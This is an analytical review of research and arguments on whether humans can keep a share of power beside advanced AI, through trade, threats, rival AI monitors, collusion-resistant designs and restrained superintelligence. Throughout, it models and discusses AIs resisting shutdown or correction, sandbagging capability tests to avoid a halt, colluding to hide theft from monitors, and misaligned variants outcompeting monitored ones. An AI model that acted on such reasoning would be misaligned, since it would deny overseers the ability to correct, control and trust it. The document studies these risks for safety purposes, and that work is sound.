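Salib and Goldstein begin with the law, which treats AI systems as property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would prefer one that shares 80%, so it has a reason to switch off or reprogram the one it has. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, which gives humans a stronger reason to shut it down.

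They argue that threats of punishment would do little to prevent this, because the AI already expects to lose everything. Giving the AI a right not to be shut down would not help much either, because humans could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI improved, and the right would benefit the AI only by making humans worse off.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs private-law rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as one in which humans provided computing power and an AI provided a cure for cancer. Each deal would leave both sides better off, and a war would end all future deals.

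Trade could discourage attacks by making peace worth more. Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful, but 5 if it attacks a peaceful opponent. If both attack, each gets 1, and a side that stays peaceful while the other attacks gets nothing. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade adds 4 to each side's payoff when both stay peaceful, that payoff rises to 7, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

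Even with trade, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1 by fighting and 0 by staying peaceful. For peace to hold, each side must also believe that the other will choose peace. If trade later became worth only 1 to the AI, peace would give it 4, and it would again do better by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein expect trade to stay valuable for longer than many people think, partly because of comparative advantage. But their analysis, like Goldstein's work on war, covers only moderately powerful AIs. Mohseni points out that it excludes AIs so capable that they might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them, which might be true of a superintelligence.

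### What an indifferent AI would pay

Mohseni's paper is an unreviewed preprint, but its main result takes only a few lines of algebra. Humans get a share x of one unit of resources, and an AI gets the remaining 1−x. The AI's capability, κ (kappa), is how much of its own goal it achieves per unit of resources.

The AI needs human workers, institutions and infrastructure to be fully productive, and humans need at least a share x̄ to keep these going. If humans get less, the AI's output per unit drops to θ times its full level, where θ is again the AI's independence.

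If the AI pays humans enough to keep them working, it produces κ(1−x). If it keeps everything and works without them, it produces κθ. An AI that does not care about humans will therefore pay them only if x is less than 1−θ. For humans to gain from the deal, x must also be greater than x_h, the share that would leave them exactly as well off as they were before AI. A deal that benefits both sides is possible only if

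θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

If resources are five times as productive when humans use them, x_h is 0.2, which gives the limit of 0.8 described earlier. If humans needed 30% of resources to sustain their work, the limit would be 0.7.

Suppose θ is 0.7 and humans get 25% of the resources. The AI produces 0.75κ with their help and only 0.7κ without it, so it accepts the deal. If θ is 0.85, giving humans even 20% would leave the AI with 0.8κ, which is less than the 0.85κ it could produce alone. Capability multiplies both sides, so it cancels out. An AI that became a thousand times more capable would still give humans a share if it remained just as dependent on them.

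Smith and Mohseni can therefore both be right about comparative advantage. Human work is worth something to the AI whenever θ is below 1. But humans will be as well off as before only if their work is worth more than the resources they need.

Even when a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. Suppose θ is 0.5, x_h is 0.2, x̄ is 0.05, and a breakdown in bargaining would leave humans with half their pre-AI welfare. If bargaining power is equal, humans get about 24% of the resources and are better off than before AI. If the AI has 80% of the bargaining power, they get about 15% and are worse off, even though the AI depends on them just as much in both cases.

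Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of settings. A deal that would benefit both sides was possible in 62.3% of them, but bargaining produced one without any help from alignment in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities, but they do show that need alone is not enough to secure a deal.

In one scenario where independence, bargaining power and the harm conflict would do to humans all rise together, trade stops making humans better off when θ reaches about 0.34, even though a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until about 0.67.

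Competition among AIs could increase the human share. If several equally capable AIs wanted to work with humans, they would bid against one another until humans received the full value of their cooperation, 1−θ. That would be at most 30% of the resources if θ is 0.7 and at most 5% if θ is 0.95, however many AIs compete.

Trade can preserve a human share, but the maximum share shrinks as AI becomes more independent. The human share behaves somewhat like the stable middle in the one-variable example, which falls toward zero as c does, but it might end more suddenly. If x̄ is 0.05, any deal must give humans at least 5% of the resources, because a smaller share would not sustain their work. Once θ passes 0.95, 5% is more than the AI gains from that work, so it gives humans nothing.

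### Threats as leverage

An AI that no longer needed humans might still pay them to avoid a fight. Mohseni uses γ (gamma) for the damage humans could do to the AI if bargaining failed, measured as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity. This threat raises the most the AI would pay from 1−θ to 1−θ+γ, provided the payment is also enough to sustain human work.

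For example, if θ is 0.9 and γ is 0.15, the AI would accept any human share below 25%, which includes the 20% that humans need. If the AI is fully independent, humans can secure that 20% only through threats, and they must be able to destroy more than a fifth of the AI's potential output.

This gets harder as AI improves. Suppose humans can always destroy 3 units of the AI's output. When κ is 10, that is 30% of the total, so the AI would rather give humans a fifth of the total than lose that much. When κ is 100, it is only 3%, and the AI would rather accept the loss. Threats keep their value only if the damage humans can do grows with the AI's output.

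A peace that depends entirely on threats also gives the AI a reason to disarm humans, since it would be better off if they could not hurt it. Mohseni still recommends preserving the ability to harm AI, because it would be humans' only remaining leverage over an AI that neither needed nor cared about them.

### How much would the AI have to care?

Once humans have no leverage, their welfare depends on alignment. In Mohseni's model, the AI gives a weight α (alpha) to human welfare and a weight 1−α to its own goal. Giving a share x_h to humans costs a fully independent AI κx_h in output. It restores human welfare to its pre-AI level, which the model sets at about 0.63. For the gain to outweigh the cost,

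α must exceed κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63).

This minimum applies however the two sides bargain, and the AI has to care even more if it has all the bargaining power. The requirements below are for x_h = 0.2.

| AI capability, κ | Minimum alignment, whatever the bargaining rule | Alignment required if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

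The level of alignment required approaches 1 as the AI's capability grows, whatever units one chooses for the AI's output and for human welfare. The exact numbers depend on those units, so an engineer could not measure an AI's alignment as 0.97 and declare it safe.

But this happens only if resources become more productive for the AI than for humans. If AI technology also raised human productivity in step with κ, then at a capability of 100, human productivity would be 500 times its pre-AI level instead of 5 times. The minimum alignment would stay at 0.24, and humans would need only 0.2% of the resources to be as well off as before, though a share that small would hardly count as sharing power.

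An AI that had learned to care about a rough measure of human welfare, such as reported satisfaction, would be less aligned than it appeared. If half of that measure reflected real welfare and the other half was something the AI's choices did not affect, a nominal alignment of 0.97 would have the same effect as 0.94, which would no longer be enough at a capability of 100.

### Getting through the transition

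Mohseni also shows how the commitment problem could make humans halt progress that would benefit both sides. In the model, after a first round of bargaining, humans can keep the present deal or let the AI become stronger and bargain again. In one worked example, humans wastefully halt progress in 65% of the later conditions if the AI does not care about them. With alignment at 0.8, the figure rises to 86%, because the AI gives humans a better deal today and they have more to lose. They always continue only when alignment is close to 1. A binding promise from the AI would also solve the problem, and Mohseni recommends arranging one while humans still have leverage.

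Humans would also have to know how capable the AI was. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI would have a reason to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests. Suppose avoiding a halt is worth 10 to the AI and tests detect sandbagging 40% of the time. The AI then gains by hiding its abilities if it loses less than 6 by doing so. An aligned AI would do the same if it valued being allowed to continue, so sandbagging would not show that an AI was misaligned. This result assumes that highly capable AIs are rare enough for humans to keep trusting those that look weak. Researchers have shown that language models can underperform on purpose when prompted or trained to. Mohseni concludes that a rule for halting AI should not depend on capability alone.

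Even an AI that depended heavily on human labour might not have to pay much for it. If several identical groups can provide the same thing, such as technicians with the same skills, they will undercut each other until none is better off than without a deal. Humans keep leverage only if someone controls a chokepoint, such as the supply of advanced chips, or if workers bargain together. Even then, leverage held by some humans need not protect the rest. In Mohseni's example, the 5% of people who control what the AI needs stay better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI does not care about them. The other 95% already need an alignment of 0.81 for that when θ is 0.5. This gap depends on the assumption that the majority have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

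### Must AI become independent?

Mohseni assumes that AI will need humans less as it becomes more capable. This would require AI to do all the work humans now do, and robots to run the whole supply chain for computing, from mines to chip factories. A highly capable AI that could not repair its own power stations would still depend on humans. New kinds of human work might also keep appearing, as they have since the industrial revolution, in which case θ might never reach 1.

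Some very unequal partnerships in biology have lasted. Most complex cells still rely on mitochondria for much of their energy. But the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired something that made them unnecessary. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. These cases suggest what may happen to a partner that is no longer needed, but they aren't evidence that AI will stop needing humans.

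Some people hope that AI will need humans for something other than labour. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks humans have a lasting advantage because people care about other people. This might preserve jobs for nurses, actors and athletes, but their customers would be human. It wouldn't give an AI with no interest in human company any more reason to support them.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) suggests that human creativity and capacity to surprise could motivate an AI to cooperate. If the AI valued these things and could not produce them itself, it would depend on humans in Mohseni's sense. But it might be satisfied with a few thousand interesting people. It would then have little reason to support billions more, unless they could offer something different or everyone bargained together.

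### Would an independent AI want what humans have?

The claim that humans would need almost perfect alignment also depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as AI becomes more capable, it gets ever more value from an extra unit of resources, relative to what humans get from it. With the premise, about 42% of the 16,384 combinations required an alignment above 0.9. None did when Mohseni dropped the premise and kept the value of the AI's goal fixed as capability grew.

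An economic model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* helps to show when an AI's demand for resources might be limited. An AI that makes paperclips would leave forests alone at first because it has no use for wood, but it might learn to turn wood into metal and then use the forests too. Even an AI that had to make exactly one million paperclips might keep using resources to check its count. An AI with a modest goal could therefore still demand a lot of resources, unless its designers also limited how much effort it put into being certain.

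Matthew Barnett, who wrote *Consider granting AIs freedom*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from AI's independence. Mohseni reports him as arguing that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them, and that humans who only want to consume take few resources to satisfy. Mohseni accepts that humans would be no worse off than before AI if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs. The relationship would no longer benefit both sides, but that would matter little to people who could carry on with their lives.

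The disagreement is about whether AI would leave those lives undisturbed. AI could harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. An AI with limited wants might have no reason to do this, but one with unlimited wants would eventually want the resources humans were using. Barnett's argument is therefore a strong objection to the idea that independence alone makes AI dangerous, but it is little reassurance if AI's wants are unlimited.

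People may want to be able to correct the AI as well as consume, which requires the AI to accept correction even when that interferes with its goal. Suppose humans value control and consumption equally, and the AI's goal has a maximum value of 1, which it has almost reached. If each full use of human control had a 10% chance of changing what the AI did, the AI would need an alignment of at least 0.17 to accept it. If human control always worked, it would need at least 0.67. More effective oversight interferes more with the AI's goal, so the AI has to care more about humans to allow it. A modest AI might leave humans all the food and land they wanted and still refuse to let them overrule it.

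## Could rival AIs check one another and protect humans?

Humans who could not overrule a superintelligence might get another superintelligence to do it for them. Similarly, someone who would lose an argument with a company's lawyers hires a lawyer, and the company's competitors have their own reasons to expose its wrongdoing. If several superintelligences watched one another, humans might keep a share of power they could not defend alone.

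### Paying AIs to inform on one another

The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin has made this case in several essays. He thinks that most people picture advanced AI as a corporate slave, an ever-spreading blob or a single all-powerful ruler, and that all three lead to disaster. *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023) proposes a fourth kind, in which AIs are separate individuals that others can hold responsible for what they do.

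The most capable AIs would have to be separate, because AIs controlled by one company or government cannot be rivals. An AI that exposed a rival's faults would earn a useful reward, such as memory or processing power. An AI that grew more capable and behaved well could reproduce, but only by splitting into smaller AIs, so that none became too big for the others to challenge. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brin adds that people should demand identification from any AI before doing business with it. Without it, an AI could cheat someone and return under another name.

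The scheme is meant to stop any AI from getting away with abuse. The AIs would detect abuse, but humans or their institutions would have to judge the accusations, grant the rewards and keep the competing AIs roughly equal. One of Brin's readers remarked that competitive games need rules and referees, and Brin agreed.

Brin (2026), in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, draws his historical evidence from markets, democracy, science, courts and sports, where rivals expose one another's errors and cheating under shared rules. He calls this the only method that ever tamed human predators. But those predators were about as clever as the people who caught them. If two superintelligences accused each other of fraud and no human could follow the evidence, the people judging the dispute would have to guess who was right. Brin admits that some AIs will try to cheat, perhaps in ways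 he can't imagine, and that "there comes a point when you must trust your children".

### Giving each AI a limited job

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wants to avoid creating such individuals at all. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that researchers had too often imagined superintelligence as a single mind pursuing goals, and proposed thinking of it as a range of services that perform tasks.

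His more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes how people could organise such services for a large project. Several AI systems propose competing plans, and others look for flaws in them. Humans choose a plan with advice from AI. Specialised systems then each carry out part of the plan with a fixed budget and limited authority, while monitors report problems. A system that only has to finish a job on time and within budget has little reason to gather resources or resist being switched off.

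This design is meant to stop a faulty or deceptive component from controlling the whole project. Humans enforce it by choosing plans and setting limits, and rivalry among proposers and critics helps humans choose well. If it worked, AI would have enormous ability but little power of its own, which is closer to full human control than to a mixed arrangement.

Humans would still have to make real choices, unlike the representatives in Sahoo's scenario, who just approve whatever their AI advisers prefer. Other people could also build the open-ended agents that Drexler's design avoids. He accepts this, and argues only that high capability does not require such agents.

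*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a narrower recent design that combines several models so that one safe model can protect users from the others. The method gives an answer only if the models agree on it closely enough. It could stop a compromised model from hiding a flaw in computer code. Whoever runs the software enforces the method, so the AIs don't have to want to expose one another.

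The combined system can still be several times riskier than its safest member. With a factor of ten, the talk's example, a safest member that produces harmful output 5% of the time would limit the combined system's rate only to 50%, which is useless. If the safest member would write sabotaged code only once in a billion attempts, the limit would be one in 100 million. The method therefore suits harms that a well-behaved model would almost never cause by accident. It checks answers, and would not by itself restrain an AI already acting in the world.

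*Liberty by Design*, an online book from 2025, applies the idea to government. It assumes that AIs obey their users and focuses on the danger of a leader who commands too many of them. It proposes giving legislatures and courts AI of their own, because they could not otherwise keep up with an executive branch run by superintelligence. Humans in those institutions would enforce the check. This would protect citizens from a would-be tyrant, but not from AIs that had stopped obeying anyone.

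### Would the AIs cover for one another?

Adding more monitors does not help if they side with the AIs they are monitoring. Drexler thinks designers can prevent this. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reproduces his 2019 argument that collusion gets harder as AIs differ more in their abilities, knowledge, situations and roles, especially if some roles are adversarial, such as auditor and competitor. He would also give the systems different training and restrict communication between them.

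A small example shows why collusion can be fragile. Suppose an AI could gain 10 by secretly taking resources from humans. Four other AIs would notice, and humans pay 3 to the first one that reports a theft. The thief would have to pay each witness at least 3 to keep quiet, or at least 12 in total, which is more than it would gain. Humans can deter the theft with a single reward because the thief has to bribe every witness.

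If humans could offer a reward of only 2, a thief could buy silence for 8 and still profit from a theft worth 10. The reward also has to grow with the gain from theft. If AI progress raised that gain from 10 to 1,000, humans would have to offer more than 250, and they might no longer own anything worth that much to a superintelligence.

The example also assumes that each AI wants the reward for itself. Copies of one model may not need a bribe if a gain for one copy advances a goal they all share. Mohseni notes that copies, or AIs run by the same developer, may bargain as a single party. This is a practical problem for Drexler's design because developers often build many products on one large model, so a planner and its critic may differ only in their instructions. Very capable AIs might also predict one another well enough to cooperate without exchanging a message.

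AIs can collude even when they are real rivals. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which competing pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit communication. AI agents based on language models have done the same, and in another study such agents divided up markets between them. The sellers were competing for customers, but they all benefited from higher prices. Rival AIs could similarly benefit from colluding at humans' expense.

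Human companies fix prices too, and competition authorities often catch them by offering leniency to the first cartel member to confess. This is a reason to think collusion can be broken, and Brin proposes something similar for AIs. But leniency works because the authority is outside the cartel and can punish it.

Running many AIs does not by itself make them rivals. Suppose a developer ran a thousand agents on similar tasks and intended to keep them separate, but some found a way to exchange messages and planned a theft. An agent with nothing to gain from reporting the plan might join in or stay out of it, and neither would protect the victim. Brin's proposal would reward AIs for informing on others, and Drexler's would give some AIs the job of finding faults, but designers would still need to test whether the barriers between the AIs held.

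### A balance that leaves humans out

AIs could watch one another closely and still ignore what happened to humans. They could agree on rules that protect only one another, which is also an objection to giving AIs property rights.

Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* quotes an early version of Brin's proposal, in which humans look up at a great diversity of "mega minds" that hold one another to account. It also quotes an objection from the writer Michael Anissimov, who thinks Brin treats AIs too much like people. He argues that humans evolved in groups and care about belonging to them, but an AI might not care at all about an invitation to join society unless someone had carefully designed it to. The essay argues in response that AIs would not need to feel grateful, because the advantages of belonging to a civilisation would be too great to refuse.

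That may be a good reason for an AI to join a civilisation, but not necessarily one that includes humans. A society of AIs could offer most of the same advantages once AIs could supply one another with energy, chips and research. Until then, humans could make their own protection a condition of access to these things.

Rivalry among strong powers has had mixed results for weaker ones. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory without inviting any African ruler. Siam did better. Britain and France each preferred an independent Siam to one controlled by the other, and in 1896 they agreed to leave the core of the country alone, though both took territory at its edges.

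Humans might survive as a similar buffer if each AI would rather see them keep a resource than let a rival have it. The AIs would not have to need humans or care about them. But the arrangement would hold only while the AIs distrusted one another too much to divide the resource among themselves, and humans would have little influence over how long that distrust lasted.

### When the least generous AIs grow fastest

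Competition could also harm humans even if the AIs had no agreement with one another and none of them intended harm. In a 2021 story, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" of companies that automate their management and trade increasingly with one another. Companies that keep humans involved fall behind. Eventually the automated companies use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

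Trivedi and colleagues give a smaller example. Competing AI assistants make extra restaurant bookings so that their users are sure to get a table, and the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. On a night when every restaurant is fully booked, tables stand empty and hundreds of people cannot eat out. Each system has followed its instructions, so making each one more faithful to them would not fix the problem.

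Mohseni's selection model, which appeared at the start as an example of a true knife-edge, shows how much checking it would take to keep competition from favouring AIs that give humans nothing. An aligned variant leaves humans a share x_a of the resources it controls and keeps 1 − x_a. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing. Monitors catch it with probability q and take a fraction σ (sigma) of its resources, so on average it keeps 1 − σq. If variants grow in proportion to what they keep, the misaligned share of the population, z, changes according to

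dz/dt = z(1 − z)(x_a − σq).

Misaligned variants spread when the expected sanction for cheating, σq, is smaller than x_a, the amount an AI gives up by being generous. The sanction could also come from a developer who retires the variant or from customers who stop using it.

If the monitors come from the same AI population and only the aligned ones do their job, then q = q₀(1 − z), where q₀ is the chance of detection when every monitor is aligned. This puts the tipping point at

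z = 1 − x_a/(σq₀).

Suppose aligned variants leave humans 20% of their resources, a misaligned variant loses 80% of its own if caught, and monitors catch half of the misaligned variants when all monitors are aligned. The tipping point is then a population that is 50% misaligned. When 40% is misaligned, a misaligned variant can expect to lose 24% of its resources, more than the 20% that aligned variants give up, so misaligned variants die out. When 60% is misaligned, the expected loss is only 16%, and they take over.

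The tipping point depends on how good the monitors are and how much humans receive. A caught variant loses 80% of its resources in every row below.

| Share left to humans, x_a | Detection with fully aligned monitors, q₀ | Misaligned variants take over above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 75% of the population |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | Any share above zero |

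Rival AIs can therefore protect a small human share more easily than a large one. The more an aligned AI gives to humans, the further it falls behind an AI that gives nothing, and the more the monitors must do to offset that disadvantage. Even if all the AIs cared about humans, each would prefer that another AI provide the human share.

Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. If outside monitors always caught half of the offenders, the expected sanction would stay at 0.4, and misaligned variants would die out even if they started as 90% of the population. But if AIs became so good at hiding that detection fell below 25%, misaligned variants would spread from any starting point, however loyal the monitors were. Humans may be too slow to do this monitoring, and a separately trained AI that did it for them would need its own monitor.

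Mohseni also simulated a population in which four-fifths of the AIs began with an alignment of at least 0.99. Only these AIs acted as monitors, and detection got harder as AI became more capable. Average human welfare fell below its pre-AI level once capability had grown about 180-fold with a fixed mix of variants, about 110-fold with slow selection, and about 7-fold with fast selection. These figures depend on Mohseni's settings, but they show that competition could quickly erode the safety a mostly aligned population seems to offer.

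The model's main assumption is that AIs spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Today, however, developers decide which AIs to copy, partly according to what customers want, which is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection. Developers would soon stop copying an AI that took everything and gave its users nothing. In Mohseni's terms, humans are then imposing the sanction themselves, and they can keep doing so as long as they decide which AIs get copied.

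### Which balance would emerge?

Competition sometimes produces cooperation, among animals as well as companies. Trivedi and colleagues argue that this happens only when the parties deal with one another repeatedly and know whom they are dealing with. The parties also need ways to track reputations and punish cheats, and enough time for these to work before the damage builds up. AI often doesn't meet these conditions, since many of its dealings are anonymous and a developer can retrain a system or re-release it through a shell company. In one experiment, competition between groups led language models to cooperate, but the experimenters had built in repeated dealings with known partners.

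Brin's proposals would supply some of what is missing, because identification would let an AI build a reputation and rewards for informers would make cheating riskier. But neither would give human referees much more time. Developers can change an AI's behaviour within days, while Trivedi and colleagues note that laws and institutions can take years to adjust.

They also consider the opposite view, that one well-aligned AI would be safer than many competing ones. They concede that competing AIs can race to the bottom or collude. But they argue that a single AI would still have to act among people, companies and other software that respond to it, and that if its alignment were slightly wrong, nothing else could correct it.

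The same parties with the same incentives can often settle into several stable patterns, some much better than others. The main argument of Trivedi and colleagues is about how a society ends up in one of these patterns rather than another, a process they call "cooperation". They call an AI "solipsistic" if its developers trained it as though the world would not react to it. Releasing a very capable AI of this kind could push a society from a good pattern into a bad one that is hard or impossible to leave.

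Rival AIs might settle into a pattern of routinely reporting abuse, or into one of staying silent and punishing informers. In the earlier example, a reward of 3 is enough in the first case. In the second, if an informer loses 5 because the other AIs refuse to trade with it, the reward must exceed 5 before any AI will speak up. Breaking a habit of silence could therefore take larger rewards than preventing one, which is a good reason to have the rewards in place as soon as possible, as Brin wants.

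## Could a superintelligence choose to hold itself back?

Outside monitors and rewards for informers restrain an AI only while it cannot evade them. A superintelligence might be able to evade any outside check, but it might not want to. It could be strong enough to run the world and still leave real decisions to people because it valued their right to make them. The balance of strength would then matter much less than whether the AI had the right values and kept them.

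### Three designs

Growiec's one good outcome depends on an AI that pursues humanity's extrapolated volition. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the original plan for such an AI, discusses at length when the AI should do nothing. In its example, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. The AI should work out what Fred would ask for if he knew more and thought faster. It should do the same for everyone else, and act only where people's answers agree.

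The AI would need much stronger agreement to push people toward one particular future than to keep them out of a bad one. Suppose it calculated that people's remote future selves would probably treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. It should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would not guess but would call a programmer or shut itself down. Yudkowsky adds, in a remark quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that if those wishes could settle on several outcomes, the AI should keep the options open instead of choosing. The AI also would not argue with people, because he wants them to invent their own philosophies.

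Yudkowsky imagines that such an AI would set a few background rules, something like laws of nature but simple enough for anyone to learn, and would not try to optimise each person's life. One of the present rules is that people grow old and die. But he thinks humanity's extrapolated wishes should determine these rules, and by the end of the essay he thinks much the same about the rules on caution. The AI would therefore leave people room to run their own lives only if he is right about what they would want.

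Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposes an "AI nanny" that he thought engineers could build within a couple of decades. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance systems and control of a huge number of robots. It would work to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods, and it would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened this work. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.

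The nanny would have to give up control within 200 years, but to a more intelligent AI rather than to humans. By then, humans would have had time to work out what kind of AI they wanted. A later version of the proposal, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a nanny that blocks runaway AI progress forever.

A narrower AI would intervene only to prevent catastrophes. It would not cure diseases or end shortages, and it would let people fight ordinary wars and elect bad leaders. Tegmark's gatekeeper is an extreme case because it prevents only the creation of another superintelligence. *First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes a similar guard, based on a digital copy of a human mind, on the grounds that Goertzel's nanny would itself be superintelligent and hard to control. This guard would also have some other duties, such as speeding up medical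 research.

### Why restraint might last

An AI that pursues goals will usually judge any change to itself by the goals it has now. Suppose an AI assigns a value of 10 to a world in which people run their own affairs, and 6 to a more efficient world that it runs for them. Someone offers to reverse these values. The modified AI would take over and be satisfied with the result, but the unmodified AI makes the decision. It values that result at only 6, so it refuses. Yudkowsky concluded early on that an AI with fixed goals won't let anyone tamper with them. Goertzel adds that "absolute power corrupts absolutely" describes human psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to become greedy.

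If this is right, restraint could hold shared power in place much as the factor (c−h) does in the one-variable example. When people got lazy and left more decisions to the AI, it would hand some of them back. The level c would depend on the AI's values, and a more capable AI would be better at defending those values, so c would not have to fall as capability rose. Few other arrangements have as strong a case for being stable indefinitely.

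However, an AI would defend bad goals just as firmly, so one with a slightly wrong idea of self-determination would keep it. Restraint would be an attractor for AIs that start with mistaken values only if something moved them toward the right ones, and goal preservation doesn't do that. Yudkowsky tries to solve this with an AI that would begin by asking what sort of AI people would want, and rewrite itself to match. Programmers who started with somewhat different designs might then end up with the same one, but he admits that different designs might still lead to different AIs. Goertzel would tell his AI nanny to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its goals, but he admits that it might misread that instruction too.

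The AI's restraint would also have to outweigh the usefulness of power for almost any goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro is known for arguing that power is useful in this way. Goertzel replies that the argument applies to AIs competing with others about as strong as themselves, which his nanny would not have to do. His reply seems hasty, because an AI without rivals could still use more resources to fight disease or look for threats. Letting people decide is a more promising goal in this respect, because an AI cannot achieve it by making more of the decisions itself.

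According to the Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that making a nanny AI safe would mean solving most or all of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel thinks a nanny would be far easier to build, because it would not have to keep its goals while repeatedly redesigning itself. That removes one hard problem, but someone would still have to specify what counts as interfering with people.

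### Competition with less restrained AIs

In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", Joe Carlsmith says he thinks human workers clearly cannot compete with advanced AI in the long run, but human values might. Parents who hire a security guard don't need to be strong themselves, because the guard protects what they care about. Similarly, AIs could do all the work and fight all the battles on behalf of human values.

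The hopeful view depends on the assumption that an AI with good values can copy everything a ruthless rival does to gain resources, and differ only in what it does with them afterwards. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption. Carlsmith thinks it may well be false. He imagines "locusts", AIs that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An AI that wanted to use the galaxy for something else would not burn it up, so it would reach the next one after the locust.

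Good values may handicap an AI in other ways too. It might refuse to lie, take time to reflect, protect frail humans, or spend resources to keep its own values from changing. Carlsmith is discussing good values in general, but an AI that held back for humans' sake would probably have all of these handicaps. It would also have to leave people land and energy and wait for them to decide.

A head start might only postpone the problem. Suppose a restrained AI begins with a hundred times as many resources as a rival, but doubles them every eleven months while the rival doubles its resources every ten. The rival catches up after about 61 years. If defence is easier than attack, the restrained AI could still keep what it had while the rival grew elsewhere. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence is easier at perhaps 80% for conflicts in space. Carlsmith is surprised that people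 feel so sure about space warfare.

If two AIs would both lose by racing, each has a reason to accept a binding deal to slow down, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such deals. They would not work with locusts, which do not regard the waste from racing as a loss. The usual answer is to prevent such AIs from being created or from growing. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this, but it frightens him. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him, and he worries that it could lead to tyranny or permanent stagnation.

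Goertzel's nanny and Tegmark's gatekeeper both avoid competition by suppressing it. Such an AI can be gentle with humans in general only if it is strict with other AIs and with any human who wants to build one.

### Would the values drift?

The argument for goal preservation works only if the AI has definite goals and can tell whether a change would affect them. Goertzel expects this to hold for systems whose designers write the goals out explicitly. He is less confident about an AI modelled closely on the human brain, because its designers would only partly understand how it works. Today's leading AI systems learn their behaviour in training and have no written list of goals that reliably controls them, so they are closer to the brain-like AI.

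Even a small risk of error adds up over repeated redesigns. If an AI redesigned itself a thousand times, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its restraint each time, it would have about a 63% chance of losing it at some point. If the risk per redesign were one in ten thousand, the chance would still be about 10%. Goertzel's nanny avoids most of this risk by hardly redesigning itself at all, but that would leave it further behind any rival that escaped its notice.

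The AI might also come to want power for its own sake. To protect people, it would have to spend centuries gathering resources and watching for threats. Carlsmith points out that valuing such means as ends can be a competitive advantage, and that competition happens at many levels, including within a single system. Parts of the AI that took more computing power than they needed might gradually crowd out the parts that did not.

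Human values change too, and a faithful AI would have to decide which ones to follow. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Even many opponents of slavery would have been appalled by interracial marriage. An AI that held people to the values they had when they built it would prevent that kind of moral progress, but one that followed where their values were heading would probably do things that horrified the people who switched it on. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", one broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before launch and answer only yes or no, but a judge from 1800 might well have said no to the America of 2000.

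### What if people vote to hand over more?

People might ask the AI to make more of their decisions, as they do in many accounts of gradual disempowerment. Nothing on Goertzel's list would make his AI nanny refuse, at least until its 200 years were up, because it avoids only what a large majority would oppose. An AI that always accepted would protect human power from every other threat, but people could still vote away their share in a single generation.

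Yudkowsky's AI might overrule a free vote if people chose to give up their freedom. It would give some weight to what they wanted at the moment, but it could give more to a prediction that they would later be horrified by their choice. Yudkowsky expects voting to take over gradually as people become wise enough for their decisions to match what they would want on reflection. John Stuart Mill accepted a similar limit on choice when he argued that no one should be free to sell himself into slavery, even though he opposed most interference in people's lives.

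As a compromise, the AI could accept any transfer of power that people could reverse and refuse the rest. For a similar reason, Yudkowsky would start with an AI that follows everyone's combined wishes, because humanity could later switch to one that follows each person's wishes separately, but could not switch back. But a legal right to take back a decision may not be enough. The models of delegation suggest that people lose skills they stop using, and after fifty years they might keep renewing the AI's authority because nobody remembered how to manage without it.

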